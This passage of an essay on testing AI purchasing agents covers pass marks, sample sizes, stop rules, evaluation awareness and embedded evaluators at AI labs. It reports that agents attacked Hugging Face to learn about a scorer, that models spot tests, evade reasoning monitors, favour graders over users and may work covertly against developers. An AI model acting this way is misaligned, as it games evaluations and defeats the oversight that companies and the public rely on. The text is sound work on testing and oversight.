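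A better measure is the share of requests that end with the right goods on order, on time, at a fair price, with accurate records and without a person having to fix anything. If a request is impossible, a prompt and correct explanation counts as success. CNAS (2025) made the general point that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

The company then writes down its pass marks before anyone runs a test:

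| Verdict | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Requests handled correctly with no attack | At least 95%, and no worse than the human buyers |
| Suitable | Time the buyers spend on repairs | At most two hours a day |
| Survivable | Requests handled correctly under attack | At least 90% |
| All three | Days with a serious failure | Below 1%, with 95% confidence |

A serious failure here means that the agents pay an impostor, make a payment over the limit without approval, lose records, enter a system they have no permission to use, or make a false report that conceals one of these.

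The comparison with human buyers helps the company judge whether its pass marks are realistic. Dave Coppler, of the Air Force's 46th Test Squadron, told the National Academies workshop that on active duty he had judged whether a system was "good enough" by comparing it with what the Air Force already had. The buyers should handle a sample of the same requests, including the false invoices, because people also pay false invoices.

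If the company later changes one of these marks, it should report the result against both the old mark and the new one.

The agents' software also needs to record every payment, message and database change from the start. Chad Bieber, another workshop speaker from the Pentagon's AI office, warned that adding instruments to AI software later might change how it operates. The company should therefore require these records in its contract with the vendor.

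### Choosing the conditions

Testers have to combine difficult conditions deliberately, because a heavy load, a slow database and a clever attacker may coincide only once in several years of ordinary business.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Load | 400 or 1,000 requests a day |
| Duration | One day, or ten days without a reset |
| Faults | None, a slow database, or an outdated price list |
| Attackers | None, known tricks, or a red team that adapts |
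| Users | Simulated employees, or real ones |
| Versions | All as delivered, or one tool updated overnight |

The factors have 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations of settings. The Department of Defense manual suggests combinatorial testing, a family of methods for systematically covering interactions between factors. A common version tests every pair of settings from different factors, such as a slow database with a heavy load, at least once. The two factors with three settings can be paired in nine ways, so this takes at least nine runs, and a good plan does not need many more.

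Covering pairs may not be enough. OpenAI attributed the July attack to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. A plan that covered only pairs could have missed it. So the testers should add some combinations of three or more conditions that worry them. For this company, month-end load with a slow database and an adaptive attacker would be an obvious choice.

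The red team can work first with the vendor's help and then without it, as red teams do on military networks. It should also write new attacks for the agents being tested.

### How many days to test

These stress runs are meant to find faults. To estimate how often serious failures happen, the company needs a separate series of runs that follow the mission profile. Each run simulates one working day for the whole company, with all 20 agents. It starts from a database that already holds weeks of the agents' work, and the testers draw that day's requests, faults and attacks at random from the profile.

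If the chance of a serious failure is *p* per day, the chance that *n* independent days all pass is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 1%, this falls below 5% when *n* exceeds

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so the testers need 299 days. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all of them. A clean record over 299 days therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%.

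A very good system can still fail this test by bad luck. If its true rate is 0.1%, it has a 74% chance of 299 clean days. The company can reduce this risk by allowing a failure or two in a longer test:

| Serious failures allowed | Days needed | Chance that a system with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The company has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans a 299-day test, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 days. A system with a 1% failure rate now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the vendor repairs the fault during the test, the count of days restarts at zero, because the earlier days tested a different version.

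The pass mark is also less demanding than it sounds. At a 1% daily failure rate, a company that works 250 days a year has a 92% chance of at least one serious failure each year. To show that such failures happen less than once in ten years, the testers would need 7,488 test days without one.

The result is also an average over the mission profile. About 30 of the 299 days would be month-end days, and 30 days without a failure would support only a claim that the month-end failure rate is below 9.5%. If heavy load is the main worry, the testers should run extra month-end days and report them separately.

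Testers must also base the sample size on the number of independent runs. Fifteen days with 20 agents produce 300 agent-days, but the agents share a database, a model and a set of suppliers, so the test contains only 15 independent runs, one per day. Fifteen days without a failure support a daily failure rate below 18%.

### What repetition costs

If each request costs 50 cents of computing, the 299 days cost about $69,000, while 299 of the Army's network exercises would cost about $47 billion. The lower cost is the biggest advantage that testers of agents have, because it lets them measure a failure rate directly. Military testers often have to rely on one exercise and a statistical model.

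Checking the results may cost more than producing them. The 299 days would produce 5,980 daily agent transcripts. At roughly $300 each, which is what METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost, reading them all would cost about $1.8 million. Software can do much of the checking by comparing payments and orders with the original requests. People could then read the transcripts of failed jobs and a random sample of the rest.

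Real people cannot work at a computer's speed either, so the company might run the agents with real employees and suppliers for only ten days, while a buyer releases each payment by hand. Ten days without a failure would support only the claim that the daily failure rate is below 26%, so this evidence is nearly as limited as an army's. The live trial is still necessary because simulated employees may be more patient and precise than real ones. If the agents score much lower in the live trial than in the simulation, the company should suspect the simulation before it attributes the gap to chance.

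### When to stop and when to test again

The test plan should state who can stop the test. This should be the tester in charge, without needing the approval of the manager who wants the agents in service. The tester would halt every agent at once if:

- an agent reaches a system outside the test environment, or real money moves without a buyer's release;
- agents exchange messages by a route that nobody provided;
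- an agent alters the records of its own work;
- the recording equipment fails, so that the testers could no longer recognise a serious failure.

The testers should check the isolation between runs and practise a full halt before the first day. They should not stop early just because the results look good, since the 299-day calculation assumes that they complete the test.

After the agents go into service, a new version of the model should trigger the full test. Changing an instruction, tool or spending limit, or increasing the number of agents from 20 to 30, requires at least a shorter set of automatic checks with every agent running. A newly published attack should prompt another session with the red team.

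Monitoring can reveal changes that nobody announced, such as a supplier's new invoice format. Suppose the agents handled 97% of requests correctly in the test. They now handle about 2,000 requests in an ordinary week, so the standard error of the weekly figure is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 2,000) ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

If the company retests whenever a week's result falls below 96%, chance alone will trigger a retest about once in four years, assuming requests fail independently. Retests will be more frequent than that because one bad price list can spoil many orders at once, but many of them will have a cause worth finding.

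The vendor may replace the model every month or two. A company that can simulate 50 days overnight could repeat the 299-day test within a week, before the next replacement. It would have to keep the old version running during the test, so the contract should specify how long the vendor will support that version.

### When an agent recognises the test

A radio performs the same whether or not anyone is testing it, although its operators may try harder when observed. An AI agent, however, may notice signs of a test, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy database, and behave differently.

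Newer models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its system card, or safety report, described more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). So testers cannot rely on an agent's written reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

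Suppose the purchasing agents recognise 80% of the simulated days as tests and never fail on those days. Only about 60 of the 299 days then provide evidence about ordinary work, and 60 days without a failure support the conclusion that the failure rate is below 4.9%. If the agents recognised every test, 299 days without a failure would prove nothing about their behaviour at work. The testers do not know what percentage of tests the agents recognise, so they cannot correct for it.

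Agents that recognise a test can also behave worse in it than in ordinary use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, and ordinary purchasing has no such scorer. Apollo also refers to joint work in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continued. If an agent tries to please its grader, the test measures how well it guesses the grading criteria.

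The company can make the test harder to recognize by building test days from real requests and supplier emails, with names and sums changed consistently. It could also test the agents during ordinary work, as many companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails. A hired red team could send the agents one false invoice each working day, with the payment blocked, which would give 250 trials a year among thousands of genuine messages. This would not measure everything, but an agent would have few clues that an invoice came from the red team and not a criminal.

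### Open-ended work and shared mistakes

A purchasing request can have several good answers and many doubtful ones, whereas a missile either hits its target or misses. For example, the cheapest bolts may come from a supplier who delivers late. Two experienced buyers should therefore independently grade the same sample of the agent's orders, and the company should settle their disagreements before it trusts an automatic grader.

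A grader's mistakes weaken the sample-size rule. If the purchasing test's grader, like the labelling model that Cemri and colleagues used, detects 77% of serious failures, 299 days with no recorded failure support a failure rate below 1.3% rather than below 1%. This correction is small, but it assumes that the grader misses failures at random. If the grader is a copy of the agents' model, it may miss the same failures that the agents do not recognise.

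The National Academies warned of the opposite risk, that testers who hold AI to narrow requirements could reject a system that does better than anyone expected. For example, an agent might find that two departments are ordering the same paint and combine the orders. The test plan should let a human buyer count that as a success if the buyer gives a written reason.

The most awkward difference from a military unit is that the 20 agents are copies, so they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per day of paying a false invoice. If they fail independently, about 2% of days include at least one false payment, and a 299-day test has a 99.7% chance of revealing the problem. If they always fail together, by paying the same false invoice on the same day, only 0.1% of days include a false payment, and the test has a 26% chance of revealing the problem. The average number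 of false payments is the same in both cases, but in the second case the company could lose 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 in one day.

Shared failures are therefore more damaging and harder to find by random sampling. The red team should try every successful attack on all 20 agents and record how many it works on. The company should also use ordinary software to cap the agents' combined daily payments. This would limit the loss even if the test missed the weakness.

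### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that buys agents can test them at work, but it cannot see how they were trained or how the same model behaved in the developer's lab. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

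Anthropic and OpenAI both began something like this in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

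The terms differ from one another and from DOT&E's:

| Evaluator | Basis | Access | What can be held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Federal law | Must approve the test plan before an operational test starts | Classified findings, but Congress still receives them |
| METR at Anthropic | Company agreement | Employee-like | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four-month pilot | Selected models and training records, and pre-approved staff | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff |
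| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week pilot | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic's right to redact them mattered a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

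For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR was allowed to disclose this restriction, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. The new evaluators have deeper access, but outsiders still cannot check the reasoning, much as they cannot check DOT&E's classified findings on IBCS.

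OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the approved list.

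Apollo cannot publish information from even approved conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to its terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Under such terms, no one could have published the company commanders' complaints about their WIN-T vehicle without the manufacturer's confirmation or separate evidence.

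The projects also differ in scope. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Apollo will look for models that work covertly against their developers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's project is closer to what the military calls developmental testing, which is useful but does not give the public an independent assessment. None of these announced projects would show the manufacturer how 20 agents will handle its invoices.

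*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. A delay with a fixed limit is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could exploit. Delaying a finding about how well the company follows its own rules protects nobody outside the company.

DOT&E's strongest advantage is its power to reject an inadequate operational test before the test starts. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which puts some pressure on the company. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the full report. The committee is independent of the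 company's managers but belongs to the same organisation, whereas DOT&E reports to Congress as well as to the Pentagon.

DOT&E is legally independent, but it has still lost most of its staff, and its testers have sometimes lacked access, for example to commercial clouds. A private evaluator is more vulnerable because a company can decline to renew a pilot. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on the company for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

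The manufacturer can arrange more independence than this at little cost. Its internal auditors, rather than the purchasing department or the vendor, could approve the test plan, keep the withheld cases and report to the board. The vendor could correct factual errors and would have 30 days to repair a security flaw before other customers learn of it, but it could not influence the verdict.
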